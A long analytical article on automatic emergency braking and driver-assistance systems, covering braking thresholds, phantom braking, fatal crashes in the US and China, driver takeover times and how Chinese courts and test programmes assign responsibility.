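Swerving two metres to the side at a lateral acceleration of 5 metres per second squared takes 0.9 seconds at any speed, ignoring the time needed to straighten up. At 60 km/h, the last moment to brake and the last moment to swerve are almost the same. At 120 km/h, a driver can still swerve more than a second after it has become too late to stop. A system that brakes in time to stop will therefore sometimes brake when the driver was about to change lanes.

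### The probability at which braking is worthwhile

Let p be the probability that the obstacle is real, C_miss the cost of not braking for a real one, and C_false the cost of braking for nothing. On average, not braking costs p × C_miss and braking costs (1 − p) × C_false. Braking is the better choice if

(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

This assumes that braking prevents all the harm from a real obstacle. If the car can no longer stop in time, C_miss should include only the harm that braking would still prevent.

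If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false stop, the system should brake when the probability of a real obstacle exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. Even that probability can be hard to reach, because so few of the candidates that the software examines are real obstacles in the lane.

If one candidate in 1,000 is real, the odds start at 1 to 999. Evidence multiplies those odds by a factor that depends on how much more often it appears with a real obstacle than without one:

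| Factor | Odds | Probability | Brake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 to 999 | 1.0% | No |
| 100 | 100 to 999 | 9.1% | Yes |

The break-even factor is about 20. If only one candidate in 100,000 were real, the factor would be about 2,000, even if the harms of a false stop and a missed obstacle were unchanged. A maker can therefore require very strong evidence for braking even if it doesn't care more about false stops than about crashes.

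Even with a factor of 100, ten out of eleven stops would be false. Braking is still the better choice on these numbers, but few drivers would tolerate so many false stops. A driver who switches the system off loses its protection against every later obstacle, and C_false should include that loss.

These numbers are invented, but some field evidence suggests that real obstacles are rare among stationary detections. Grove, Atwood and colleagues (2016), in *Field Study of Heavy-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems*, followed 150 American lorries over more than three million miles. The lorries detected obstacles by radar alone and had a separate alert for stationary objects. The researchers checked video of 454 such alerts and judged 442 false. Overhead structures or objects on bends had often triggered the false alerts. None of the 454 alerts came before a real conflict.

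None of the 454 alerts involved a conflict, so the true share that do is probably below about 0.7%, even though the software had already judged these objects worth an alert. Drivers received up to 2.5 of these alerts in 11 hours of driving, so a lorry that braked hard for each one could have made two false emergency stops in a long working day. A modern system with a camera should do better, but these figures explain why designers were reluctant to let radar alone brake for stationary objects.

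The ratio of 50 is less certain, and it changes with speed. According to a study the NTSB cites, the probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% for an impact at 74 mph (119 km/h) and below 1% at 39 mph (63 km/h). The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit a stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it began full braking 146 feet (45 metres) away. Braking too late to avoid a crash can therefore still prevent most of the harm.

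False stops also become more dangerous at speed. If two cars travelling at the same speed brake equally hard to a standstill, the gap between them must be at least the distance the rear car covers before its driver reacts. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, that is 25 metres at 60 km/h and 50 metres at 120 km/h. A loaded lorry needs a longer gap because its brakes are weaker. The harm from missed obstacles and from false stops rises with speed, so the formula alone doesn't establish whether the threshold should rise or fall.

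### Ford's limit at 65 mph

The Mach-E's adaptive cruise control (ACC) uses a fixed speed threshold instead of this kind of weighing. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), ACC ignores stopped vehicles that the sensors have never detected moving, because Ford wants to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges. Ford also told the NTSB that the software is more likely to select the wrong target at the long ranges that high speeds require, and that it believes the rest of the industry views the risk similarly.

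Physics supports part of this argument. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) brakes moderately, so it has to start much earlier than automatic emergency braking (AEB). A car travelling at 65 mph needs about 141 metres to stop if it brakes at 3 m/s², compared with about 53 metres at 8 m/s². At 141 metres, conventional radar often isn't precise enough to show which lane an echo comes from.

A fixed limit is harder to defend. It sets the formula's threshold at 100%, so ACC would ignore a stopped lorry even if the radar and camera gave the same position for it. That would make sense only if the sensors could never provide good enough evidence at that range. The limit also means that ACC may slow for the lorry at 64 mph but not at 66 mph, although the stopping distance under full braking differs by only about 3 metres.

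A threshold that rose gradually with distance would avoid the jump and still exclude doubtful echoes. Ford may have preferred a fixed limit because it is easier to test. But according to the NTSB, the owner's manual does not mention the limit, so drivers have no obvious way to know that they need to pay extra attention above 65 mph.

### Warnings, gentle slowing and hard braking

A false warning annoys the driver, whereas a false emergency stop can cause a crash. A warning is therefore worthwhile at a much lower probability, even though it helps only if the driver reacts. Gentle slowing lies between the two. The costs below are again invented, with a false emergency stop counting as 1:

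| Response | Cost if nothing is there | Harm prevented if the obstacle is real | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.02 | 20 | 0.1% |
| Gentle slowing | 0.2 | 25 | 0.8% |
| Full braking | 1 | 50 | 2.0% |

On these figures, a warning or gentle slowing would be worthwhile in the earlier example with a probability of 1.0%, even though full braking was not. A system that can only brake hard or do nothing would do nothing in that case, and so make no use of the evidence.

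Real systems show the same pattern. Grove and colleagues classified each activation by whether it came before a real conflict, concerned a real object that required no evasive action, or was false. They called the makers of the two systems A and B:

| Activation | Before a real conflict (A / B) | False (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| Following-distance alert | 0.6% / 0.1% | 3% / 0.7% |
| Stationary-object alert | 0% / 0% | 98% / 97% |
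| Impact alert | 9% / 15% | 4% / 15% |
| AEB | 31% / 60% | 0.4% / 27% |

The stronger the response, the more often a real conflict followed. B's figures for AEB are imprecise because they come from only 30 activations.

Cars also warn far more often than they brake. *Field Study of Light-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2018) reports data from 1,021 Cadillacs driven nearly 12 million miles. The cars braked automatically, or strengthened the driver's own emergency braking, about once every 10,000 miles. In an earlier study by the same group, cars gave forward collision warnings about once every 70 miles. At those rates, a car driven 12,000 miles a year would have about 170 warnings and one braking event.

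Even warnings have a drawback, because drivers may learn to ignore them. Grove and colleagues surveyed safety managers, who all agreed at least somewhat that false alerts affect drivers negatively. In interviews, the managers worried that drivers would stop trusting the system.

Slowing gently gives the software more time to collect evidence. Suppose a car travelling at 120 km/h detects a possible obstacle 117 metres ahead and needs two seconds to confirm it. If the car holds its speed for those two seconds and then brakes fully, it hits the obstacle at about 63 km/h. If it slows at 2 metres per second squared while the software checks, it is down to 106 km/h after two seconds and can then brake fully and stop just short.

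If nothing is there, the car has lost 14 km/h. A following car that did not react would have closed the gap by only 4 metres during those two seconds, compared with 16 metres under full braking. This is a strong argument for letting ACC respond to doubtful stationary objects at motorway speed, a response that Ford's rule prevents.

Gentle slowing must start earlier than an emergency stop, at a distance where signs and bridges produce more false candidates. A car that lost 14 km/h at every second bridge would irritate its driver and disturb the traffic behind. The system therefore still has to filter candidates, but it can slow gently for objects that don't yet justify an emergency stop.

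Some production systems already vary how hard they brake. Flannagan and colleagues found that only 0.5% of events involved the strongest level of automatic braking, or about six in nearly 12 million miles. But many of the weaker activations were too brief to slow the car noticeably, so they did not provide the early slowing described above.

### Phantom braking on the road

On 18 April 2026, an XPeng car using the company's driver assistance braked to a stop in Dali, in south-western China, and the car behind hit it. The driver's pregnant wife, who was in the car, was not hurt. According to 世界新聞網, the driver said he had been travelling at 37 km/h and that the car had mistaken a lamp post's shadow for an obstacle. XPeng blamed an "irregular target" on the right, which it did not identify, and promised to improve how the system handles such scenes.

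The maker of the Hyptec car that hit a works vehicle also used the word "irregular" for obstacles that its system might not recognise. Unusual objects can cause both missed obstacles and false stops, and lowering the braking threshold for all of them would reduce the misses but increase the false stops. The XPeng driver also said that the company had called its AEB somewhat too sensitive and advised him to switch it off until an update. If he had followed that advice after the false stop, he would have lost the system's protection against real obstacles.

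Eleven drivers in France have filed a legal complaint, saying their cars braked suddenly without warning. Topalidou (2026), in *Drivers in France take legal action over ‘phantom braking’*, quotes one whose car stopped from 100 km/h on a motorway. The Transport Ministry is investigating possible faults in software or sensors. The complaint is evidence that drivers take the problem seriously, but not of how common it is.

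The American regulator, NHTSA, has more reports about lorries. Its investigation EA25006 covers allegations that AEB brakes when nothing is in the way on Daimler Trucks North America's Freightliner Cascadia and Western Star 5700 lorries from model years 2017 to 2022, an estimated 250,000 vehicles. *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), the NHTSA document that opened this stage of the inquiry, lists 347 separate reports, including 24 that involve a crash and 13 that involve an alleged injury. One report involves a fatality, although the document's tally of deaths is zero.

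Daimler says that the vast majority of false activations are very brief and slow the vehicle by about 5 mph. But drivers' earlier reports to NHTSA ranged from slight, momentary braking to a complete stop in the lane. According to Trucking Dive, some drivers described the problem when approaching bridges and overhead signs, which is consistent with radar's difficulty with height.

Cars have drawn similar complaints. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* covers an estimated 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports. It lists 475 separate reports, with three crashes and eight injuries.

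Stopping in a live lane can be dangerous, whatever the reason. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two American examples. On 6 October 2025, a lorry struck a Tesla Model 3 that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida and pushed it into another lorry. On 31 October, a pickup hit the back of a Model 3 that had stopped on a motorway in Mesa, Arizona. Both Tesla drivers died. Electrek matched the crashes to reports that Tesla had filed with NHTSA, and those reports confirm that driver assistance was engaged.

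Tesla redacted the descriptions of both crashes and the software versions as confidential, so the public doesn't know why the cars stopped. The cause could have been phantom braking, a fault, or a deliberate stop, which some driver-assistance systems make when the driver doesn't respond to alerts. These deaths therefore can't be attributed to a low braking threshold, but they do show that C_false depends heavily on how long the braking lasts. A car that stays stopped in its lane is an obstacle to everyone behind it for much longer than the second or two of hazard created by brief braking.

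### Do false stops justify the thresholds?

The makers' argument would be strongest if false braking were common or often caused crashes. In the lorry study, Grove and colleagues found nine false AEB activations, fewer than one per 300,000 miles. A's single false activation didn't slow the lorry. B's eight lasted 0.29 seconds on average and slowed the lorry by less than 3 mph. In some of the nine cases, the driver was also braking.

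Unneeded braking for real vehicles was much more common. In roughly 160 of the 264 AEB activations, the system correctly detected an object but no evasive action was needed. Unneeded alerts and braking of this kind mostly resulted from the lorry driver's actions, such as overtaking, changing lanes or following closely. Better obstacle recognition would not remove these activations, because the system wrongly predicted what the driver would do.

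Flannagan and colleagues had no video, so they could not count false activations, but their data set an upper limit. Braking events that began above 10 mph and lasted at least 0.16 seconds occurred about once every 32,000 miles. Even if all of them had been false, a typical driver would have experienced one in nearly three years. The researchers also looked for places where cars braked repeatedly, as they might at a bridge the system mistakes for an obstacle, and found none where more than one car had braked. This is weak evidence that such places are rare, since about 1,000 cars spread over 46 states would seldom pass the same bridge.

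None of these studies gives a rate of rear-end crashes after false braking. Grove and colleagues recorded no crash around any AEB activation, but only nine of the activations were false. Even if one false activation in ten caused a crash, there would be a 39% chance of seeing no crashes in nine. They also didn't classify an activation as false if a conflict followed it, so they would have counted a near miss caused by false braking as a real conflict.

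Overall crash rates offer an indirect check, because a system that often caused rear-end crashes should raise them. Flannagan and colleagues compared crashes severe enough to trigger an automatic emergency call. Cars with AEB had 0.110 non-frontal crashes per million miles, compared with 0.145 for similar cars with no forward collision system. Non-frontal crashes would normally include being hit from behind, so there is no sign of a large increase in rear-end crashes. But the two groups of drivers probably differed in other ways, since AEB can hardly explain why non-frontal crashes were 24% lower when frontal ones were only 11% lower. Many rear-end collisions are also too mild to trigger a call.

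IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020) reports 12% fewer crashes for lorries with AEB than for lorries with neither AEB nor forward collision warning. AEB therefore probably prevented more crashes than it caused among lorries too. Lorries with forward collision warning had 22% fewer crashes. False braking could account for part of the gap between the two figures, but so could differences between the haulage companies.

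The defect reports allow a rough estimate of the threshold. Crashes featured in 7% of the Daimler reports and 0.6% of the Honda reports. If each of these crashes was as harmful as the one that braking would prevent, and false stops had no other drawbacks, C_false would be 7% or 0.6% of C_miss, giving thresholds of about 6.5% and 0.6%. The true share of false activations that end in a crash is probably lower, because drivers are more likely to report those that do. On this evidence, the risk of being hit from behind doesn't justify waiting until an obstacle is nearly certain.

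This does not prove that makers have set their thresholds too high. Ford has not published what probability its confidence level of 5 represents. When real obstacles are rare, even a threshold of 2% requires strong evidence. The low rates of false braking also come from systems with the existing thresholds, and lowering those thresholds would increase false braking, perhaps steeply.

The decision depends on how many extra false stops a maker would have to accept for each additional obstacle detected. Engineers plot this as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the share of real obstacles detected and the share of false candidates accepted at every threshold. Better sensors or software can raise the first share while lowering the second. NHTSA found that three versions of Daimler's own AEB, Detroit Assurance, had similar rates of complaints, while another supplier's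 system, OnGuard, had a significantly lower rate on the same models and model years. This suggests that some false braking comes from the system's design and is not necessary for detecting obstacles, unless OnGuard also misses more of them.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026) asks Daimler for the required false-positive rate, the ROC curve and the threshold for each stage of warning and braking. It also asks for stored data on individual braking events, including how hard and how long each vehicle braked. Those data could show whether a lower threshold would prevent more harm than it caused, at least for the lorries the request covers. Daimler may ask NHTSA to keep its answers confidential.

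## Work zones and temporary structures, and the time left to the driver

Roadworks put barriers, cones, water-filled plastic blocks and parked lorries where traffic normally drives. These objects stand still, so a radar filter may discard them, and their shapes vary so much between sites that a camera system trained on a fixed list may not recognise them. Even a vehicle designed to absorb collisions and protect the crew, like the one the Hyptec car hit, can count as irregular.

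On an ordinary motorway, the map and the lane markings help keep a car away from fixed structures that its sensors detect poorly. In a work zone, both may still show the road as it was before the work began. In *我曾信任系统，直到它操控着车撞向石墩* (2025), a report by the Shanghai news outlet 上观新闻, a professional tester of driver-assistance systems says maps show that there are roadworks but not which side of the road they are on. An engineer adds that temporary speed limits may be missing from the map data, so the car has to read them from signs.

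Temporary signs can also cause errors. The same tester was travelling at 90 km/h on an elevated road when his car approached a damaged "slow" sign. Most of the sign's character had fallen off, leaving a ring of flashing red lights, and the car braked hard as if for a red traffic light. He had expected the mistake and already had his foot over the accelerator, so he overrode the braking almost at once.

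### Following the wrong line

In its simplest form, lane-keeping software finds the line on each side of the car and steers for the point halfway between them. If y_L and y_R are the sideways positions of the left and right lines, the target is

y = (y_L + y_R) / 2

In a lane 3.6 metres wide, each line is 1.8 metres from the middle of a centred car, and the steering target, midway between the lines, is straight ahead. If the left line has worn away and the software uses another line 2 metres further left, the target moves 1 metre to the left. The software still detects two clear lines, so it may not alert the driver.

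A car owner described an error of this kind to 上观新闻. She was travelling at 110 km/h on the Shenyang–Haikou expressway when her car followed a stray white line that cut diagonally across the road, moved into the next lane without signalling and collided with a car coming up from behind. She still did not know why the line was there. By her account, the maker replied that the system had registered the car as going straight, so it had no need to signal.

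### Mountain View, March 2018

At 9:27 a.m. on 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot left its lane on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at 71 mph (114 km/h). The driver died. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the approach from data stored in the car.

The barrier separated the through lanes from an exit on the left. The area in front of it was a gore, a paved triangle that traffic is not meant to enter, marked by a white line on each side. The gore was 192 metres long and widened to 5.3 metres at the barrier. If it widened evenly, it was about as wide as an ordinary lane 60 metres before the barrier.

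The line between the Tesla's lane and the gore was worn and faded along the first half of the gore, while the line on the far side was much clearer. The lines were readily visible to a human eye. Tesla's engineers thought the software had probably lost the lane briefly, picked up the clearer line, or both. The sun was also shining towards the camera, but the investigators could not determine whether it affected the software.

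| Time before impact | Distance to the barrier | Speed | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 s | 286 m | 66 mph | Followed another car about 26 m ahead |
| 5.9 s | 171 m | 64 mph | Steered left towards the gore |
| 3.9 s | 114 m | 62 mph | No longer detected a car ahead and began to accelerate |
| 1.9 s | 58 m | 65 mph | Continued to accelerate |
| 0 s | 0 m | 71 mph | Hit the barrier's crash cushion |

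As in Culver City two months earlier, the car accelerated towards an obstacle because ACC no longer had a vehicle to follow. This time the Tesla, rather than the lead vehicle, had left the lane. With an apparently empty lane ahead, the car sped up towards the 75 mph the driver had set.

FCW gave no alert and AEB did not brake. The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed either function to detect this kind of object. Under the braking assumptions used earlier for the Mach-E, the Tesla needed about 49 metres to stop when it was still 58 metres away, so the brakes, at least, had enough time.

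A Toyota Prius had crushed the crash cushion, a device that collapses to slow a car gradually, 11 days before the Tesla crash. The highway patrol had not reported the damage. When maintenance workers discovered it eight days after the Prius crash, their supervisor had cones and a plastic barricade put out until a replacement could be found. On the morning of the Tesla crash, the barricade was lying flat in front of the cushion. The NTSB concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if the cushion had been working.

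Human drivers had also struck the cushion at least five times in the three years before the Tesla did, and one of those crashes was fatal. But the Tesla's error was more repeatable than a human lapse usually is. Data from the driver's earlier commutes showed two similar swerves to the left, on 27 February and 19 March, apparently at the same gore. Both times his hands were on the wheel and he corrected the steering within two seconds. After the second, he texted a friend that Autopilot had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning".

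On the day of the crash, a game was open on his phone, and the data use was consistent with playing it. The car had detected no hands on the wheel for the last six seconds. It gave no warning because Autopilot then allowed up to three minutes without hands in such traffic. The NTSB attributed the crash first to Autopilot steering into the gore because of its limitations, and then to the driver's distraction and overreliance. It listed the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor.

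Tesla later changed the software to alert a driver immediately if it detected unusual lane lines and no hands on the wheel. The NTSB could not say whether this change would have prevented the crash. Tesla also added a collision warning and avoidance function called "Drivable Space", whose name suggests that it checks for free road without having to classify the obstacle.

### Anhui, March 2025

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on the Deshang expressway near Tongling, in Anhui province. Roadworks had closed part of the expressway, and a temporary diversion led traffic past concrete barriers. The car warned its driver before it hit one of the barriers and caught fire. All three women in the car died.

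According to a timeline published by Xiaomi and reported by 上观新闻, the car was travelling at 116 km/h on navigation-guided driver assistance. The system warned of an obstacle ahead at 22:44:24, and the driver took over at 22:44:25. The car hit the barrier at 97 km/h between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28.

These times leave two to four seconds between the warning and the crash. They are in whole seconds, so the true interval could be up to a second shorter or longer. The manufacturer supplied them, and the police had not published their findings when the article appeared in April 2025.

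If the car slowed steadily, it was roughly 60 to 120 metres from the barrier when the warning came. At 116 km/h, it needed about 59 metres to stop under full braking. Full automatic braking from the moment of the warning would therefore probably have stopped the car or greatly reduced its speed. The car slowed by only 19 km/h, which would take little more than half a second under full braking.

AEB did not brake because Xiaomi had not designed it to brake for such an object. According to Xiaomi, the car's FCW and AEB responded only to vehicles, pedestrians and two-wheelers. AEB did not respond to cones, water-filled barriers, stones or animals, and Xiaomi said that similarly equipped cars from other makers had the same limits. Concrete barriers are not among the three targets, though the reported list of exclusions does not name them. The car's speed was within this AEB's working range of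 8 to 135 km/h, so speed was not the reason.

The navigation-guided system evidently detected something, since it warned of an obstacle. The car therefore had some of the information needed to avoid the crash, but the function allowed to brake hard had no rule for using it. Confidence in the detection may also have been too low to justify more than a warning, but Xiaomi's timeline doesn't give a confidence level.

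The car was the version without lidar, which prompted speculation that lidar would have given the driver more time. It might have, but the engineer who spoke to 上观新闻 pointed out that lidar's useful range also depends on how well the software works with the sensor. Even with an earlier warning, AEB would not have braked if it still responded only to the same three target classes.

A lower speed would have helped more reliably. A driver who had used the road said the work zone had a 40 km/h limit. If so, the car was travelling at almost three times the limit, and its software may not have had that information, since maps can omit temporary limits. At 40 km/h, the car would have stopped in less than 9 metres after the brake command.

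The tester who spoke to 上观新闻 thought that the system might have braked hard before reaching the cones if the driver had left it in control. This is a guess, and relying on it would be dangerous because drivers cannot know which obstacles the system will brake for. However, a driver who takes over in the last seconds may cancel braking that the system was about to begin.

### How long a takeover takes

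A driver who responds to an alert has to look up, understand the scene and move a foot to the brake before the car begins to slow. If this takes t_r seconds and the brakes need another t_b to build up force, a car travelling at speed v and braking at a needs a warning time of at least

T = t_r + t_b + v / 2a

The best-known figures in the Chinese debate come from Zhu Xichan, a former professor at Tongji University. 黄 (2026), in *碰撞前10米辅助驾驶“消失”，接管窗口再引争议*, reports that simulator tests by Zhu's team found an average of 1.7 seconds between the alert and the crash. Drivers needed an average of 2.3 seconds to recognise the alert and take over effectively.

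The article gives no sample size, traffic scenario or publication for the tests, and it doesn't explain what the drivers were doing beforehand. Researchers normally choose when the alert sounds in a simulator, so the 1.7 seconds may describe the scenarios they programmed, perhaps based on real crashes, and may not be typical of cars on the road. The 2.3-second average is more useful, although it doesn't show how much slower some drivers were.

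Drivers also seem to react faster when the danger is closer. A Tongji laboratory study that 黄 cites found that drivers reacted in about 1.2 seconds when they started about 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, but took up to 3 seconds when the starting gap was more than 2.5 seconds. The article does not indicate whether any of these drivers were using driver assistance.

The table shows the formula's results for those three reaction times, with 0.2 seconds for the brakes and a deceleration of 1 g. Each entry gives the warning time needed to stop and the corresponding distance.

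| Reaction time | At 116 km/h | At 80 km/h | At 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 s | 3.0 s (98 m) | 2.5 s (56 m) | 2.0 s (22 m) |
| 2.3 s | 4.1 s (133 m) | 3.6 s (81 m) | 3.1 s (34 m) |
| 3.0 s | 4.8 s (156 m) | 4.3 s (96 m) | 3.8 s (42 m) |

At motorway speed, the shortfall is more than two seconds, rather than the 0.6-second difference between 1.7 and 2.3 seconds, because the driver still has to stop the car after taking over. In Anhui, a driver with an average reaction time would probably have hit the barrier even with four seconds' warning. In Xiaomi's timeline, the driver took over after about one second, faster than Zhu's average. But a driver who has taken hold of the wheel or touched the pedal is not necessarily braking fully, and drivers may need longer to work out what to do on a half-closed road.

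Some critics want the car to warn the driver ten seconds before it reaches an obstacle. Zhu thinks this is difficult because, above 100 km/h, the car would have to detect the obstacle at 300 to 400 metres. An engineer at a carmaker told 黄 that only expensive lidars reach 300 metres, and that the range can fall to about 150 metres in extreme weather. Even 150 metres would be enough for an average driver at 116 km/h, if the software recognised the danger as soon as the sensor measured it.

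Some handovers come far later than that. 黄 describes a car on the Shanghai–Kunming expressway whose navigation-guided assistance reportedly switched off at 120 km/h, about 10 metres behind a lorry. The article does not give the lorry's speed or the reason the system switched off. The driver had 0.3 seconds before impact if the lorry was stationary, or 0.9 seconds if it was moving at 80 km/h. In either case, he could not have avoided the crash by reacting to the handover, though he might have noticed the shrinking gap earlier.

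Li Xiang, chief executive of the carmaker Li Auto, said at a software launch that nearly half of crashes involving driver assistance happen as the driver takes over. He called a sudden handover legal but extremely unsafe for people. The article reporting his remarks gives no data for the figure, and he was promoting a product. Even if the figure is right, it does not show that handovers cause these crashes, because systems tend to hand over when a crash is already close.

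### What manuals exclude and advertisements promise

Carmakers disclose many of these limits, mostly in the owner's manual. The carmaker's manual described at the start excludes much of what a driver might meet in a work zone. Leapmotor, another Chinese maker, warns that its system may not recognise stationary or irregular objects. Xiaomi tells drivers in the SU7's manual not to rely on navigation-guided assistance in sudden emergencies.

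Tesla's manual for the Model X contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limits. It advised drivers not to use automatic steering in construction zones and warned that ACC might not brake for stationary vehicles, especially when the car is traveling above 50 mph and the vehicle ahead moves out of the way. But the NTSB points out that drivers could switch Autopilot on wherever it detected lane markings. Drivers therefore had to avoid unsuitable roads themselves.

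Warnings that the system may miss traffic cones are accurate but hard to act on, because the driver cannot tell whether it has detected the cones ahead. The safe response is to assume it has not and brake early every time. Few people will keep doing that if the car has slowed smoothly for everything they have met so far.

第一财经 describes advertisements for assistance that works in every situation and at every speed, and executives who demonstrated driving with their hands off the wheel or their eyes closed. One company invented a level called "L2.999". At a launch in November 2026, a speaker claimed that drivers would be able to sleep once Level 3 cars arrived. Level 3 cars can drive themselves in some conditions, but the driver must stay awake to take over when prompted.

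Some drivers confuse "assisted driving" with "intelligent driving". One woman told 上观新闻 that she had thought the two terms meant the same thing. Her car turned the wrong way at a junction, stopped, then turned back and hit a stone post at the roadside. She had waited for the system to correct itself because it never prompted her to take over. Advertising was not her only source of information, since the salesperson had told her that the technology was immature.

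By contrast, the owner whose car followed the stray line took hold of the wheel, as manuals require, and the maker's technicians later told her that she should have trusted the system. They said it would normally have centred the car again once the line ended. If her account is accurate, the company expected her to supervise the car but criticised her for intervening.

Some carmakers now describe their systems more cautiously. In March 2025, Tesla removed the word "Autopilot" from the name of its driver-assistance package in China, citing new official requirements.

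### How Chinese courts assign blame

Chinese courts have so far held drivers criminally responsible when a car using driver assistance kills someone. 第一财经 reports the sentences in two of the crashes described at the start.

In the Suzhou case, the driver who killed the man setting out a warning triangle was using navigation-guided assistance. According to the judgment, the car's system could not recognise or avoid stationary obstacles on the road. The court did not accept this as an excuse, finding that the driver had trusted the system too readily and neglected his duty of care. It gave him a suspended sentence of 11 months. He paid more than 600,000 yuan on top of the insurance.

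The Huzhou crash happened on the Lianhang expressway in May 2026. The driver had set his cruise control to 110 km/h and was looking down at his phone. The court sentenced him to one year and nine months in prison, with compensation of more than 2 million yuan.

Both rulings fit a principle that the Supreme People's Court set out in February 2026. *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the court published five guiding cases meant to make lower courts' decisions more consistent. *China's top court rules drivers liable even with assisted driving activated* (Evelyn, 2026) describes the one on driver assistance, in which a drunk man switched the system on, used a device that tricked it into detecting a driver, and fell asleep in the passenger seat. The court held that such a system "cannot replace the human driver as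 the subject of driving". The man received a month and a half in detention and a fine of 4,000 yuan.

That man's case was easy to decide because he had deliberately defeated the car's monitoring. The ruling settles who counts as the driver, but not whether a manufacturer shares the blame when its system misses an obstacle. The Suzhou and Huzhou sentences do not settle that either, because they concern the drivers' criminal guilt.

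On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued rules for civil cases involving AI that do address makers. 第一财经 explains that if a defect in a car with driver assistance and a fault by its driver combine to cause harm, the victim can sue the driver and the maker or seller in one case. Each pays according to its share of responsibility, or equally if the court cannot determine the shares. If the loss is 1 million yuan and the court puts 70% of the responsibility on the driver, the maker owes 300,000 yuan, which the victim can recover even if the driver has no money.

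Under the same rules, courts can order makers to hand over complete records of what the system did. This may matter as much as the right to sue, since a victim can hardly prove a defect without data that only the maker holds. Buyers can also claim compensation for false or misleading advertising about a car's level of automation or abilities.

每日经济新闻's *“临危甩锅”成历史！* (2026) suggests that the rules may end the practice of shifting blame to the driver by having the system switch off a second before a crash. That seems too optimistic, because the provisions it quotes do not mention late handovers, and a claim against the maker still depends on finding a defect. The published provisions do not settle whether an AEB system that ignores concrete barriers is defective. A maker could argue that the system is working as designed and that the manual lists its limits, while a victim could reply that a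 system sold for motorway use should brake for a barrier across the lane.

A draft revision of the road traffic law would continue to distinguish driver assistance from automated driving. According to 每日经济新闻, makers or importers would be penalised for traffic offences committed while an automated driving system is active. Cars with only driver assistance would still be treated in law as ordinary cars.

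### The driver as the safeguard

Makers can point out that a Level 2 driver should already be watching the road when an alert comes, so the alert is only a backup. A driver who is watching often has plenty of time. The Mountain View driver had a clear view of the cones and the barrier for several seconds, and for about four seconds after the first steering error, full braking could still have stopped the car. His two earlier corrections show that supervision worked when he was paying attention. In Huzhou, a driver looking ahead would have had a good chance of seeing the overturned van. Both Ford drivers were distracted too.

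This is a good argument for holding drivers responsible, and it gives them a reason to stay alert, but it is weaker on safety because designers have to plan for what drivers actually do. A system that works well for months gives its driver little reason to keep checking it. The driver's attention is then likely to be lowest at the rare moment when the car fails, so the driver's failures and the car's are not independent. The NTSB concluded that sensing a driver's hands on the wheel is a poor way to check whether the driver is engaged. It also found that Tesla could foresee that drivers would keep using Autopilot in conditions it was not designed for.

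Late alerts make the problem worse because a distracted driver starts responding only when alerted, whatever the manual requires. At motorway speed, the warning times reported in these crashes were too short for an average driver to stop. Blaming the driver may be legally correct, but it will not make the next distracted driver react faster. Cameras that monitor the driver's eyes could help by detecting distraction before an obstacle appears. But alerts alone may not be enough, since Xiaomi's system had already issued a distraction alert and a hands-off alert during the Anhui journey.

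Some commenters in China want the system either to stay on until it confirms that the driver has taken over or to pull over safely by itself. Staying on would help if the car kept braking while the driver reacted, but not if the software had missed the obstacle. Stopping in a live lane creates another hazard.

Slowing down at the first sign of roadworks seems more promising, because the car does not have to classify each barrier. Detecting a row of cones, a works sign or a lane marking that conflicts with the cones would be enough for it to slow down and alert the driver. A driver with an average reaction time can stop within 81 metres at 80 km/h, compared with 133 metres at 116 km/h. In 2018, Autopilot on the Mountain View car already responded to roadworks to a limited extent. It used the presence of a construction zone as one factor in setting how long the driver's hands could be off the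 wheel, although Tesla told drivers in its manual not to use automatic steering there.

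## What tests and regulations require for unusual obstacles

The main tests of automatic emergency braking (AEB) use only vehicles, pedestrians and two-wheelers as obstacles, so a carmaker loses no points if its system ignores concrete barriers. Xiaomi's AEB responded only to those three categories.

### What stands in the road

The lowest standard dates from 2016, when 20 carmakers promised to fit AEB to at least 95% of their new vehicles in the United States. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now met the final part of that promise, covering heavier pickups and vans. A system counted if it slowed the car by at least 10 mph in a test at either 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both tests, so a car could pass even if it hit the target at 15 mph in the 25 mph test.

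The institute replaced its test with a harder one in 2024. It now runs cars at up to 43 mph (69 km/h) towards a dummy car, a dummy motorcycle and a semitrailer. But it scores only the warning for the trailer, so a good result doesn't show that the car would brake for a trailer.

NHTSA's rating programme, the New Car Assessment Program (US NCAP), has planned tests at up to 50 mph with a dummy car, and slower tests with dummy pedestrians. Kelley Blue Book's *government will delay new car safety rules* reports that the agency has delayed its new requirements to the 2027 model year. A group representing nearly all major carmakers had complained that the agency had not published its procedures for pedestrian crash tests.

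Euro NCAP, Europe's programme, has the widest range of targets. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2025), in use since January 2026, specifies a car, an adult, a child, a cyclist and a motorcyclist. Laboratories may use only equipment on an approved list, which makes results comparable but also tells manufacturers exactly which shapes their systems will be tested on.

Adriano Palao, who manages Euro NCAP's driver-assistance tests, says in Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four-pronged shake-up* that small changes to the tests, such as moving the car slightly sideways or parking another vehicle beside the target, had a "tremendous effect" on results. His team concluded that some carmakers had tuned their systems to the tests rather than to real roads. The 2026 protocol therefore adds "robustness layers", which are variations on the standard scenarios.

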